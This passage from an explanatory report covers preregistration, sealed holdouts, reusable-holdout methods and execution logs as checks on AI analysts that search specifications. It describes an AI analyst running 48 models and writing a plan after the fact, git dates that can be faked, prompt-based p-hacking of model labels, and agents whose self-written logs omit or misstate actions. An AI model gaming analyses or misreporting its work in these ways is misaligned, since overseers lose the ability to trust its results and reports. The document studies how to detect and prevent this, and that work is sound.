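For tables that matched poorly, another AI agent then compared the original code with the new code and traced each divergence to a cause. The most common cause was that the paper had left out or misdescribed something the code did, followed by mistakes the agents made. A language model judged the causes, so this ranking is less certain than the comparison of coefficients, but the individual cases are easy to follow. In one paper, the data coded Democrats as 200, but the text did not mention this, and Claude Code guessed 100. Another paper reported an F-statistic without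 naming its type, and Claude Code used a Python package's default, while the original researchers had used a different formula in Stata.

These methods sections were published in leading journals and written by people who already knew what they had done. A plan is written before the analysis and is likely to contain less detail. If an AI analyst has to guess what a column means after reading a finished paper, it will have to guess more often after reading an ordinary plan, and a preference can influence each guess.

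Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should be the authoritative record of what researchers did, and that the paper should explain why. This division also suits an analysis plan. *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans*, a guide from the network Evidence in Governance and Politics (EGAP), recommends including the code for all data transformations. For the job-training data, the plan would include a short script that builds the pay variable from the tax file and a sentence explaining why people without work count as zero.

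### A plan that a program can read

A plan in ordinary prose needs a human or a language model to compare it with the analysis. If the plan is also a structured file, with one named field per choice, an ordinary program can do part of that work. The instructions that Kohler and colleagues wrote for extracting methods from papers are a good model for the fields. They require the name of every control variable and forbid summaries such as "socio-demographic controls". They also ask for each sample restriction as an exact condition together with the expected number of observations. The core of the city's plan would look like this:

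```
outcome: pay_m12
treatment: won_place
sample: in_draw == 1 and tax_match == 1
expected_applicants: 2400
controls: [age, sex, education, pay_before, pay_before_missing]
model: ols
standard_errors: HC2
claim_raised_if: estimate > 0 and p < 0.05
claim_lowered_if: estimate < 0 and p < 0.05
inconclusive_if: abs(unmatched_winners - unmatched_losers) > 0.05
```

The plan has to use the actual column names in the data. A program can then compare the plan with the regression command in the final script and list every field that differs, which gives a code review its starting point. The expected number of applicants provides a second check. If the analyst removed everyone under 25 in an earlier file, the regression command would still match the plan, but the count would fall short of 2,400.

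The plan should also include the script that builds the column `pay_m12`, because a reader can't tell from the fields whether the column contains what its name suggests. An analyst could leave out second jobs while building it, and every field would still match.

### What to add when the analyst is an AI system

A plan for a human analyst rarely has to name the analyst, but the user of an AI system can change the analyst as easily as a covariate, by switching models, rewording the request or starting again. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template that covers these choices in a preregistration, which is a public commitment to a plan before data collection. She wrote it for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, such as studies of how language models bargain, so the city would have to adapt it.

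The template asks for the exact version of the model, because "GPT-4" covers several, and for the date of access, because a provider can change a model without renaming it. It asks for prompts word for word, limits on tokens, time and retries, and rules for excluding failed responses. Her list of choices that researchers can exploit also includes the tools an agent has, the number of runs and the way of combining them. For the city's analysis, the entries might be:

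| Item | Entry in the plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Full version name, effort setting and date of access | Changing models after a disappointing result |
| Prompts | Complete text, including standing instructions | Rewording the request until the answer changes |
| Tools | Harness, statistical packages and their versions; no web access | Switching to software with more convenient defaults |
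| Number of runs | Five | Running until a favourable result appears |
| Retry rule | Restart only after a crash or timeout; keep the files of the failed run | Treating an unwelcome result as a failure |
| Budget | At most two hours and $10 per run | Extending only the runs that look promising |
| Choice of run | Report the first completed run; list the results of the other four | Picking the best of five |

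The tools entry has to name the harness as well as the model. Kohler and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in three harnesses, and 78%, 85% and 91% of the coefficients had the right sign. The best harness also used the most tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure usage), 5.6 million per run against 2.3 million for the worst, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference.

Runs also differ when the set-up stays the same. The team had two agents each attempt the task three times for each of 20 papers, and about half of the coefficients differed between attempts by a statistically significant amount. The verdict also varied across Claude Code's 20 neutral runs on the immigration question, two of which supported the hypothesis. At that rate, a user who orders five runs has a 41% chance of getting at least one that supports it. Reporting the first completed run prevents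 the user from choosing among the results, provided that the user cannot abandon the whole set and start another.

With a complete plan, the five runs should agree to the last digit, and a disagreement means that the plan has a gap or that a run contains an error. To test a draft plan, the city could first scramble the column that records who won a place, so that no run can reveal the effect of the training. It could then use several fresh runs to write the analysis from the draft, and rewrite any part of the draft on which their numbers differ.

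The settings matter less when an AI analyses data than in the experiments Vaccaro had in mind, where the model's behaviour is under study. She ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it, with nine language models and various prompts, questions and exclusion rules. The results ranged from reverse anchoring to stronger anchoring than is typical of people. A given regression has the same correct output whichever model writes the code, so most of the variation between AI analysts should disappear once the plan fixes the specification.

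The history of pilot tests is another field that carries over directly. In Vaccaro's view, a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know, because the chosen prompt may be the one that gave the expected answer. The city would likewise record any trial analyses it ran on the real data before filing. This field depends on honest reporting, and stronger proof of timing requires other methods.

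### What plans have done for human research

Nobody has yet run an experiment that gives AI analysts plans of varying precision and measures how often they report false positives. The nearest evidence comes from human researchers and concerns a confusion between registering a study and planning its analysis. The main registry for randomised trials in economics requires only an outline of the study, and an analysis plan is optional. *Ulysses' Pact or Ulysses' Raft* (Michler and Janzen, 2026), a training course for researchers, distinguishes the two: a public registry shows which studies were never published, while a plan limits the search for results within a study.

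Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, 44 with an analysis plan and 39 without. The team looked for a surplus of test statistics just above the significance threshold and a shortage just below it, a pattern that p-hacking and the selective publication of significant results both produce.

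The distributions of test statistics from registered and unregistered trials did not differ significantly (p = 0.125), but trials with an analysis plan showed less sign of p-hacking and selective publication around the 5% threshold.

This is a correlation, and researchers who write plans may be more careful in other ways. The method cannot separate p-hacking from selective publication, and it misses specification searches that push a result far past the significance threshold. Economics trials also showed little p-hacking to begin with, so there was less for a plan to reduce. Brodeur and colleagues add that the benefit might not last if journals made plans compulsory, since reluctant researchers could file empty ones. The result is at least a reason not to accept an AI analyst's registration number as evidence that its analysis was fixed in advance.

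Researchers also depart from their plans without mentioning it. Ofosu and Posner compared 93 plans with the resulting papers. In 19% of cases the paper used a different statistical model from the plan, and only one of those 14 papers acknowledged the change. The median paper left out a quarter of the planned hypotheses. Limited space and requests from reviewers probably explain many of these omissions, but a reader who sees only the paper cannot tell whether they do.

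### Plans and discovery

The main objection to plans is that they stop researchers from finding things they did not expect. Michler and Janzen compare following a plan to the episode in the *Odyssey* where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot act on what he hears, and working without one to the episode where he steers a raft by the stars. Economists have traditionally preferred to work without a plan, and some think searching through specifications is the best way to discover anything in messy data.

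Ofosu and Posner surveyed researchers about analysis plans in 2018 and received 155 replies, mostly from people who had written plans. Eleven per cent felt that a plan restricted their exploration of the data "quite a bit", 46% somewhat and 43% not at all. Fifteen per cent thought it had prevented surprising findings quite a bit. Plans also took time, with 58% spending at least two weeks on a typical one. But eight in ten said writing a plan had led them to improve the study.

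The usual reply is that a plan permits any analysis but divides the results into confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis fixed beforehand, and exploratory ones, which suggest hypotheses for later. Researchers may report both if they label them. Suppose the city's AI analyst follows the plan, finds no clear effect, and then notices a large gain among applicants aged 25 to 54. The report can include the gain as exploratory, along with the number of groups the analyst looked at. Its p-value does not have the usual meaning, because the analyst chose the group after seeing the data. To confirm the finding, the city needs new data, such as next year's lottery, and a new plan that names the age group. Vaccaro argues that the label protects discoveries, since a surprising result that passes such a test is more credible than one the researcher passed off as a prediction.

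I find no good answer in this reply for researchers who cannot get new data, which is common when studying a single recession or election.

Michler and Janzen recommend a compromise for such work, in which researchers file a basic plan, update it as they proceed, and record when and why they made each change. They used a plan in a study of weather and farm output, where the choice of satellite product, weather measure and model allowed roughly 200,000 regressions on existing data. The completed plan ran to 180 pages and contained many null results. Planning with other people's data has limits. In a second study, on household incomes during the COVID-19 pandemic, the team could not construct some of the variables it had planned.

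Labeling results as exploratory is only useful if researchers do it. In Ofosu and Posner's sample, 18% of the papers included tests of hypotheses that were not in the plan, and 82% of those papers did not mention this. An AI analyst can produce exploratory results far faster than a human team, so readers must be able to check each reported result against the plan and not have to rely on the analyst to label them.

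## Making sure the plan came before the results

A plan written after the results can be precise without restricting the analysis. The city's pay data already exist, so in minutes an AI analyst could run all 48 specifications, pick the one with p = 0.03, and write a plan that describes it, complete with column names and a decision rule. Two programmers would build the same variables from that plan, and the final report would contain no deviations from it.

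Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) stress in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that preregistration protects against p-hacking only because the data do not exist when the researcher commits to an analysis plan. If the data already exist, readers need other evidence that the analyst had not seen the results before committing to the plan.

### Dates on documents

Many programmers use git to save successive versions of their files. Each saved version, or commit, has a date and a fingerprint calculated from its contents. K-Dense's *Introducing Science Superpowers* presents instructions for AI research agents. Before looking at an outcome, the agent must write down its hypotheses, the exact analysis, the expected direction and the decision rule, and commit the document. According to K-Dense, the commit proves that the prediction came before the result.

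A Git commit proves very little to an outsider about when a plan was written. Git takes the date from the computer's clock, and a user can also enter a different one, so a plan written today can carry last year's date. An outsider can use the commit's fingerprint (its hash) to detect a later edit only if they kept a copy of the original fingerprint, because whoever controls the files can rebuild their whole history. Commits still help an honest user see whether the agent changed its plan halfway through a run.

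A registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted timestamps each deposited document using its own clock, which the researcher cannot change. The timestamp proves that the document existed by that date, but not what its author knew by then. On the AsPredicted form, researchers state whether the data have already been collected, but AsPredicted has to rely on their answer.

A user could also deposit a separate plan for each of the 48 specifications and later cite only the one that gave the desired result. An AI system can write these plans as fast as it runs the regressions. As Thomas and colleagues note, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and OSF makes every preregistration public after an embargo, so a reader can look for the other plans. Neither measure would stop someone who spread reworded plans over several registries and accounts.

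A registry date is much stronger evidence that the plan came first if the outcome had not yet occurred on that date. If the city had deposited its plan in the week of the lottery, nobody could have seen anyone's later pay. A deposit in the eighth month would be weaker evidence, because the analyst could already have compared pay after six months, which predicts pay after twelve.

### Keeping the outcomes out of reach

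For data that already exist, someone other than the analyst can hold back the outcomes. In the job-training case, the tax office could do this in four steps:

1. It gives the AI analyst a file with the applicants' background and the result of the lottery, but without their pay.
2. The analyst writes the plan and the code.
3. The city deposits both with a registry.
4. The tax office checks the deposit, releases the pay columns and records the date.

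The two dates then prove that the plan came before this release of the data, but not that nobody had an earlier copy. Withholding the data also doesn't work when they are already public, like the international survey used in the immigration experiments. Even without the file, an AI analyst may repeat published findings on a well-studied question from memory, as some did in the study by Bertran and colleagues.

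Unlike a person, an AI analyst that has seen the results can start again without them in a new session, and an auditor can read that session's context to check that no results carried over. The remaining risk is that a user who has seen the results will pass on what they learned in an innocent-looking instruction, such as "focus on applicants aged 25 to 54".

Writing code without seeing any outcomes is difficult, because real files contain blank fields and undocumented codes. The tax office could therefore provide the real pay data with the column that marks lottery winners shuffled, as in the test of a draft plan. The analyst can then see how many people have no pay, how extreme the highest values are and which covariates predict pay, but not whether winners earn more.

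With a lottery, this protection is unusually strong. Even if the analyst searches all 48 specifications for significance in the shuffled file, the one chosen will be the one that happens to favour the fake winners. If the training does nothing, that specification still has only a 5% chance of being significant with the real winners. However, the file must not contain other clues to who really won, such as a column for attendance at the course.

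Shuffling is less suitable for data without random assignment. In the immigration data, it would also break the link between immigration and each country's other characteristics, so an analyst could not see which characteristics to adjust for.

Another option is synthetic data, in which a program invents pay figures with the right format and range. These figures cannot reveal the real result unless the program copied the relationship between training and pay. But they are less likely to contain the oddities of the real file, so the code may fail when it is first run on the real data. Any repairs the analyst then makes are deviations from the plan, made while the outcomes are visible.

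### A held-out sample, opened once

All these methods stop the analyst from exploring the real relationship, but a held-out sample, or holdout, allows exploration on part of the data. The tax office could split the 2,400 applicants at random, give the AI analyst one half and keep the other sealed. The analyst may search the first half without limit. It then deposits a plan with one specification, which the tax office runs once on the sealed half. If the training does nothing, the chance of a false positive is 5%, however long the search was.

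Testing on only half the applicants makes a real effect harder to detect. Suppose the training raises pay by $100 a month and the standard error with all applicants is $46. A test on all of them would detect the effect about 58% of the time. With half the applicants, the standard error grows to $65 and the chance of detection falls to 34%.

The protection also ends as soon as the analyst uses what it learned from the holdout. If the first specification fails and the analyst tries another on the same half, the false-positive rate can rise to almost 10%. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt 2015) describes the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams adjust their models after seeing their scores on a hidden dataset. After many rounds, a team's score on the public leaderboard can keep rising while the model gets no better at predicting new cases.

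### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to consult a holdout many times. The analyst has full access to the exploration half (their "training set") but can reach the holdout only through a program called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

1. The analyst asks for the average of some quantity that lies between 0 and 1 for every person, such as the share of people who meet a condition.
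2. The program calculates the average in both halves and takes the difference.
3. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding a small random number to the threshold.
4. If the difference is below the noisy threshold, the program returns the average from the exploration half. The analyst learns only that the two halves roughly agree.
5. If the difference is above it, the program returns the holdout average plus some random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

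In an invented example, half the applicants won a place. The AI analyst measures the share of applicants who fit the claim that training raises pay, counting winners with pay above the median and losers with pay below it. If the training does nothing, the true share is 50%. The analyst tries several hundred definitions of pay on the exploration half of the data and submits three, with a threshold of 4 percentage points and a budget of 3.

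| Definition of pay | Exploration half | Holdout | Difference | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The obvious one | 51.0% | 50.2% | 0.8 | 4.5 | 51.0% | 3 |
| The best of several hundred | 54.5% | 49.5% | 5.0 | 4.2 | 50.1% (49.5% plus noise of 0.6) | 2 |
| The second best | 54.0% | 49.7% | 4.3 | 4.7 | 54.0% | 2 |

The second answer exposes a chance finding, but the third fails to expose another because each answer is guaranteed only to be roughly right. With a threshold of 4 points, an answer can easily be off by 4 points.

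To overfit the holdout, an analyst has to learn its chance peculiarities, and Thresholdout releases little information about them. An answer that confirms the exploration figure reveals almost nothing about them. Without noise on the threshold, an analyst could adjust a question until the answer just switched between confirming and not confirming that figure, and work out the exact holdout average from that. When an answer doesn't confirm the exploration figure, the noise added to it hides the contribution of individual people.

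The answers satisfy differential privacy, which means that replacing any one person in the holdout would hardly change the probability of any answer. An analysis chosen using such answers cannot depend much on who is in the holdout, so its average there stays close to the population average. Hardt explains that differential privacy still holds when each answer influences the next question, although it weakens a little each time. The budget limits how far it can weaken. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of answers that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

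Dwork and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 10,000 records in each half and 10,000 variables, all unrelated to the label that a model had to predict. An analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label was large enough in both halves and had the same sign, then combined the best 500 into a model. With an ordinary holdout, the model appeared to be right more than 63% of the time in both halves, but it could do no better than 50% on new data. With Thresholdout, its estimated accuracy was close to the truth. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables did predict the label, and the analyst could still build a good model using Thresholdout.

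These simulations used looser settings than the proof requires. For 100 questions, a budget of three, and answers within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives a holdout of about 17 million people, while the city has 1,200. Thresholdout also returns averages rather than p-values.

A simpler method from the same paper, SparseValidate, suits the city better. It answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout and limits the number of times the answer can be yes. The tax office could let the AI analyst ask up to ten times whether a specification gives p below 0.005 in the sealed half, and stop at the first yes. An analyst that reaches the tenth question has received only "no" answers, so it could have written down all ten questions before the tax office opened the holdout. The Bonferroni correction therefore applies, and the chance of any false positive is at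 most 10 × 0.005, or 5%. To get a yes, the estimate would have to exceed about $183 a month, compared with $127 for a single test at 0.05. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also proposes releasing only yes-or-no answers, and recommends using such a holdout to confirm hypotheses found by exploring other data.

### When a language model produces the data

Some studies use a language model as the measuring instrument. The city might ask one to read applicants' descriptions of their new jobs and label each job as better or worse than the last. The wording of the prompt is then another analytic choice. Withholding the labels doesn't ensure that the plan came first, because a user can run the model again at any time to produce new ones.

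Thomas and colleagues propose committing to a model that has not been released yet. The researcher develops the prompts and settings on current models, preregisters them together with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. An outsider must be able to tell from the rule whether a new model qualifies, so the rule might specify the model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. The idea works only if a prompt that produces a false result on one model often fails to produce it on the next.

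To test this, the team used two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The team tried 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it shifted the result by at least three percentage points in the desired direction.

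| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Result that counts as a hack | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Successful hacks | 23 | 44 |
| Hacks that failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 53.5% to 87.5% | 58.2% to 83.7% |

They also followed their own protocol, preregistering the experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model released afterwards was xAI's Grok 4.20, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it. In a retrospective analysis of all the models, at least 60% of hacks failed even when the researcher chose the configuration strategically, for example by picking the one with the strongest effect on the current model. Within a single company's models the rate was at least 50%, though the numbers were small. The protocol did not make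 real effects noticeably harder to detect, and the median wait for a new model was about ten days.

The diary task's threshold of 53% is very low. If each of 100 labels were a coin toss, 53 or more would favour the second day about 31% of the time. The researchers calculate that a one-sided test requires 59%, and only two of the 184 valid results reached it. Since 44 of the 184 (24%) met the lower threshold, about three-quarters of the hacks would fail on the next model even if its results were unrelated to the previous model's. The researchers found nearly the same failure rate. The protocol seems to have removed the advantage of searching, as intended, but the task is a poor test of how well the protocol would work against a strong hack.

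In the review task, only 12% of all results met the threshold, but 26% of hacks worked again on the next model. Putting ten reviews into one prompt produced false positives on three successive models: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Waiting for a better model would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one configuration. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two tasks, both with two possible labels. The protocol also does not help with the city's main analysis, because running the same regression with a new model produces no new evidence.

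### Acceptance before the results exist

Even when a plan has a reliable date, the user can still withhold a disappointing result. Registered Reports, a type of journal article that two psychology journals introduced in 2013, address this problem. Reviewers assess the question, methods and analysis plan before the researchers carry out the study, and the journal can promise to publish it whatever the results. Chambers and Tzavella (2022) explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* that once the researchers submit their results, reviewers check whether they followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Reviewers cannot reopen the debate about the methods, and the editor cannot reject the paper because of its results.

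When the data already exist, researchers submit the plan before looking at them, according to *Registered reports in forensic science*. Some journals offer a weaker version called results-blind review, in which the researchers know the results but the reviewers do not. This reduces the journal's bias towards positive findings, but Chambers and Tzavella point out that it cannot prevent p-hacking.

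Positive findings are much less common in Registered Reports than in ordinary papers. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published an early form of Registered Reports from 1976 to 1992, which allows a rough check on false positives. If extrasensory perception does not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant. *Registered reports* examined 60 papers from that period and found that 8.4% of the tests in registered papers were significant, compared with 28.4% in the others. The confidence interval for the registered papers, 4.0% to 16.8%, includes 5%.

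These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the format. Chambers and Tzavella suggest that researchers may choose it for riskier hypotheses, because they know the journal will publish a null result, and that it may attract researchers who are already more careful. The gap also varies between fields. In sport science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 70% of first hypotheses were supported in Registered Reports and 86% in ordinary papers, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.095). Across all hypotheses the rates were 54% and 79%, but the study included only ten Registered Reports.

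Preregistration without a promise to publish has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not, and did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. Some of the difference between Registered Reports and ordinary papers probably comes from the promise to publish, which removes the journal's reason to reject null results and the researcher's reason to avoid them. The city could make a similar promise by announcing, before the AI analyst sees any outcomes, that it will publish the result of the planned analysis whatever it turns out to be.

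### An acceptance rule

A reviewer of an AI analyst's work can adapt the second-stage rules of Registered Reports. Under those rules, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*, changes to the approved plan must be minor and need the editor's agreement, while researchers may add exploratory analyses at the end. For the city, the rule could look like this:

| Case | What the reviewer does | What the report may claim |
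|---|---|---|
| The analysis followed the plan, and outside evidence shows that the plan came first | Checks the code and the numbers; accepts the result whether or not it is significant | A confirmatory finding, with the p-value at face value |
| The analysis deviated from the plan for a stated reason | Asks when the analyst found the problem, and requires the planned result next to the new one | A confirmatory finding only if the reason did not depend on the results |
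| There is no plan, or no outside evidence of its date | Treats every result as exploratory | A hypothesis to test on new or sealed data |

Deviations are too common for the reviewer to reject every one. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* describes a study of electroencephalography (EEG) research in which only 15 of 92 published papers with a registered plan followed it completely. Peter Clayson, who led the study, attributes this mostly to busy researchers who leave out small changes, not to fraud. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* notes that deviations are easier to spot in Registered Reports, where reviewers assess both the plan and the finished paper, than in ordinary preregistered studies.

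Whether a deviation is acceptable usually depends on when it is made. Suppose a large employer filed its payroll late, so its workers appear to have earned nothing in the twelfth month. An AI analyst that notices this in the shuffled file can propose using the thirteenth month for everyone. If the city approves the change before the tax office reveals who won, the change cannot favour either answer.

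If the analyst notices the late payroll only after seeing a disappointing result, the correction may be just as sensible, but a reader can't tell whether the analyst would have looked for a problem after a favourable one. With an AI analyst, the reviewer can investigate this by giving several new sessions the shuffled file and the original instructions. If most of them find the late payroll and propose the same correction, the reviewer has good reason to accept it. If none do, the corrected result belongs with the exploratory findings.

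## Recording every analysis that was run

To find out whether the AI analyst noticed the late payroll before or after the disappointing result, a reviewer needs the execution log, which lists the analyst's steps in order. The plan and the final script do not show that order.

Few developers of AI research systems publish such records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 24 systems had released. Twenty systems came with code, but only nine came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run. The developers of 16 systems disclosed how they had selected the result they reported. This last figure is less certain than the others, because a second coder, who worked only from abstracts, agreed with the first about selection disclosure for six systems out of ten, compared with nine out of ten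 for released materials.

### What the log has to contain

The log should let an outsider recompute the estimates that the report omits, which requires more than a list of commands.

| Item | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and full context | Instructions, earlier results and stored notes can all influence a choice |
| Model identifier, as the user requested it and as the provider reported it | A provider can change the model behind a name |
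| Every version of every script | The final version may have replaced one that ran a search |
| Commands with their exact options | One script can run different analyses |
| Output and error messages | The output contains the unreported estimates, and an error can justify a second run |
| Fingerprints of the data files | Two runs are comparable only if they used the same data |
| Random seeds | Some results change with the seed |
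| Software environment | Another version of a package can give other numbers, or fail |
| Stopped and discarded runs | A user may have stopped a run because of its results |

The log should include the full context the model receives because the user's typed request is only part of it. Some harnesses store notes about a user and add them to the context without showing the user. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested such notes in 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. Adding a hidden sentence saying that the user liked to read a certain publisher raised the share of answers citing that publisher among their first three sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Choosing sources is a different task from choosing a regression, but a stored note that the city hopes to extend the training programme could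 reach an AI analyst in the same way, and a log of typed prompts would not contain it.

The log needs a full copy of each script as well as its fingerprint, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its fingerprint. If the AI analyst overwrites a script and the log contains only the old version's fingerprint, an auditor can tell that another version existed but not what it did.

A seed is the number that starts a sequence of random numbers. The city's planned regression doesn't use one, but bootstrap standard errors do, because they come from randomly resampling the data many times. An analyst with a p-value of 0.051 could try new seeds until one gave 0.049.

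The software environment can determine whether an analysis runs at all, as well as cause small differences in its numbers. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Samuel and Mietchen examined 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code with its output) whose declared software they could install. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 reproduced the original result. The most common cause of failure was missing or unusable software libraries.

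For the job-training data, part of a log with twelve entries might look like this, with invented names and shortened fingerprints:

```
 1  09:30:12  session A opened   Python 3.13.5, statsmodels 0.14.5; pay.csv e77b
 3  09:41:50  session A stopped  by user; files kept
 5  10:02:11  model call         requested analyst-5, reported analyst-5-0831; context copied
 6  10:03:20  file saved         analysis.py 3fa9; copied
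 7  10:03:26  command            python analysis.py; exit 0
                                 output: 48 models fitted, smallest p = 0.03 (ages 25-54)
 9  10:05:02  file saved         analysis.py b20d; copied
10  10:05:05  command            python analysis.py --ages 25-45; exit 1
                                 error: unknown sample
11  10:06:40  command            python analysis.py --ages 25-54; exit 0
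                                 output: 1 model fitted, p = 0.03
```

Entry 7 records the search, in which the script printed only the smallest p-value and the age group that produced it. An auditor can still recover all 48 estimates by rerunning the copy from entry 6. By entry 9 the analyst had replaced that script, so anyone who receives only the finished folder will find a version that fits one model. Entry 10 records a harmless typing error. Entry 3 needs an explanation, because the user stopped a session after eleven minutes and the city's plan allowed a restart only after a crash or timeout.

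### Why the AI analyst should not write the log

The simplest way to get a log is to ask the AI analyst to keep one, but the analyst can leave things out or get them wrong without intending to deceive. In a long session, the harness may shorten the context, and the analyst can then no longer see its early attempts to report them. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reported searching the Montreal region of a cloud service when its request named Ashburn.

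Vispute and Kadam propose having other programs record the same events as the agent. One sits between the agent and its tools and copies every request and response. Another logs each shell command before it runs, so a command that crashes or is interrupted by the user still leaves an entry. A third watches the working folders for files that appear, change or disappear. The agent can read these logs but cannot alter them. After the session, a further program compares the logs with the agent's own record and flags actions that the agent omitted, made up or described with the wrong inputs. Vispute and Kadam describe how they plan to evaluate the method but report no error rates so far.

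No outside program can observe why an agent did something, but the agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping because the log records when it gave them. For example, an agent might explain that it restricted the sample to ages 25 to 54 because those are the main working years. If that explanation first appears after entry 7, the agent had already seen which sample gave the smallest p-value. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves the model's reasoning out of its log, partly because it varies between models and partly because providers may prohibit customers from recording it. In an audit of a statistical analysis, that would discard useful evidence about when the agent gave its reasons.

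### K-Dense BYOK

K-Dense BYOK is a free, open-source research assistant that runs on the user's own computer with a model the user chooses. Its agent keeps a notebook of hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions. When the agent corrects an entry, it adds a new one, and the old one stays visible with a line through it. The application itself keeps a separate provenance log by monitoring the agent's actions. This log records where each file came from and how someone could obtain it again.

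Each action adds one line to the provenance log. The line records the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files that the action read or wrote. It includes a SHA-256 hash, a standard type of digital fingerprint, for each file.

When the agent uses a tool that names a file, the application knows which file the action touched. A command such as `python analysis.py` gives no such information, so the application compares the working folder before and after the command. If `results.csv` has appeared in between, it links the file to the command. Each link carries one of three labels:

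- *Observed* means that the tool named the file, or that the comparison found a change which no neighbouring action could have caused.
- *Inferred* means that the comparison found a change, but another action at about the same time could have caused it.
- *Declared* means that only the model's own statement connects the action to the file.

The fingerprints also connect the two records. If the agent cites a chart in its notebook and later redraws the chart, the application marks the citation as out of date because the chart no longer matches the version the text describes.

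Brueckner and colleagues list the gaps in this log, several of which matter for detecting a specification search. The log does not capture package versions, the Python version, random seeds or computations on rented remote machines. If the agent delegates work to a second agent, the application reconstructs that work afterwards, but if the second agent delegates to a third, the application misses the third agent's work. A very quick command can finish before the first survey of the folder is complete, so the log may omit the files it wrote. The application shortens any tool input over 4 kilobytes to a preview, which could cut off a long script. An auditor would then have to look for the full text in the saved conversation.

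The log also doesn't record what a command does internally. Brueckner and colleagues don't include printed output among the fields they describe, so a script that fits 48 models, prints the smallest p-value and saves nothing would leave one line with no result. An auditor would again need to check the saved conversation.

The agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it runs commands with the user's permissions, and the log is a plain-text file in the project folder. A shell command could therefore in principle alter the log, as could the user with a text editor. The paper's title mentions a hash-chained notebook, but the paper describes the log only as lines that the application adds and never changes.

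K-Dense's own staff ran the only evaluation in the paper. They gave 20 research prompts to K-Dense BYOK and two commercial platforms, Claude Science and Biomni Lab, and had one AI model score the resulting folders. The model could tell which platform had produced each folder. On the criteria that assessed whether someone else could regenerate and trace the work, K-Dense BYOK received 64.5% of the available points, Biomni Lab 38.3% and Claude Science 26.0%.

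These scores provide little information about the log. K-Dense BYOK earned credit for files in which the agent had recorded the software environment, and the scoring ignored the fingerprints in the provenance log. Anthropic says that its Claude Science keeps a record of code and environment inside the application, but the exported folders did not include that record. Evaluating the log would require running a known set of actions and counting how many appear in it.

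### Recording what the model received

TRACE, the software that Hagar built for his election experiment, records more of what goes into the model. It saves the complete context before each call and the exact request that the harness sends to the provider. It also records every tool definition and tool call, every change to files in the workspace, and each stored note from selection to insertion. It logs both the model identifier the researcher requested and the one the provider returned. The agent cannot access the logging program.

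Hagar also starts every run in a new, empty folder and stops the harness from loading any instruction files already on the computer. In K-Dense BYOK, up to ten conversations can share one folder. This is convenient for a researcher, but it means a result saved to a file in one conversation can influence another.

TRACE is a tool for experiments on how agents behave, and the researcher who runs it has good reason to want a full record, but the city's auditor cannot assume that the city wants one. A good design for statistical work would combine TRACE's record of the context with K-Dense BYOK's file fingerprints, add the software environment, and protect the combined record against later changes.

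### Standards for provenance

If every harness used its own format, an auditor would need a different program for each. W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, offers a common vocabulary. It describes a result using entities (such as files), activities (such as running a script) and agents (the people or programs responsible). In the city's case, a PROV record would show that the command in entry 11 used `pay.csv` and the second version of `analysis.py` and generated the estimate in the report. RO-Crate is a packaging format that adds a machine-readable file to a folder, listing the folder's contents and how they relate to one another. PROV-AGENT, by Souza and colleagues, extends W3C PROV to cover prompts and the decisions of AI agents.

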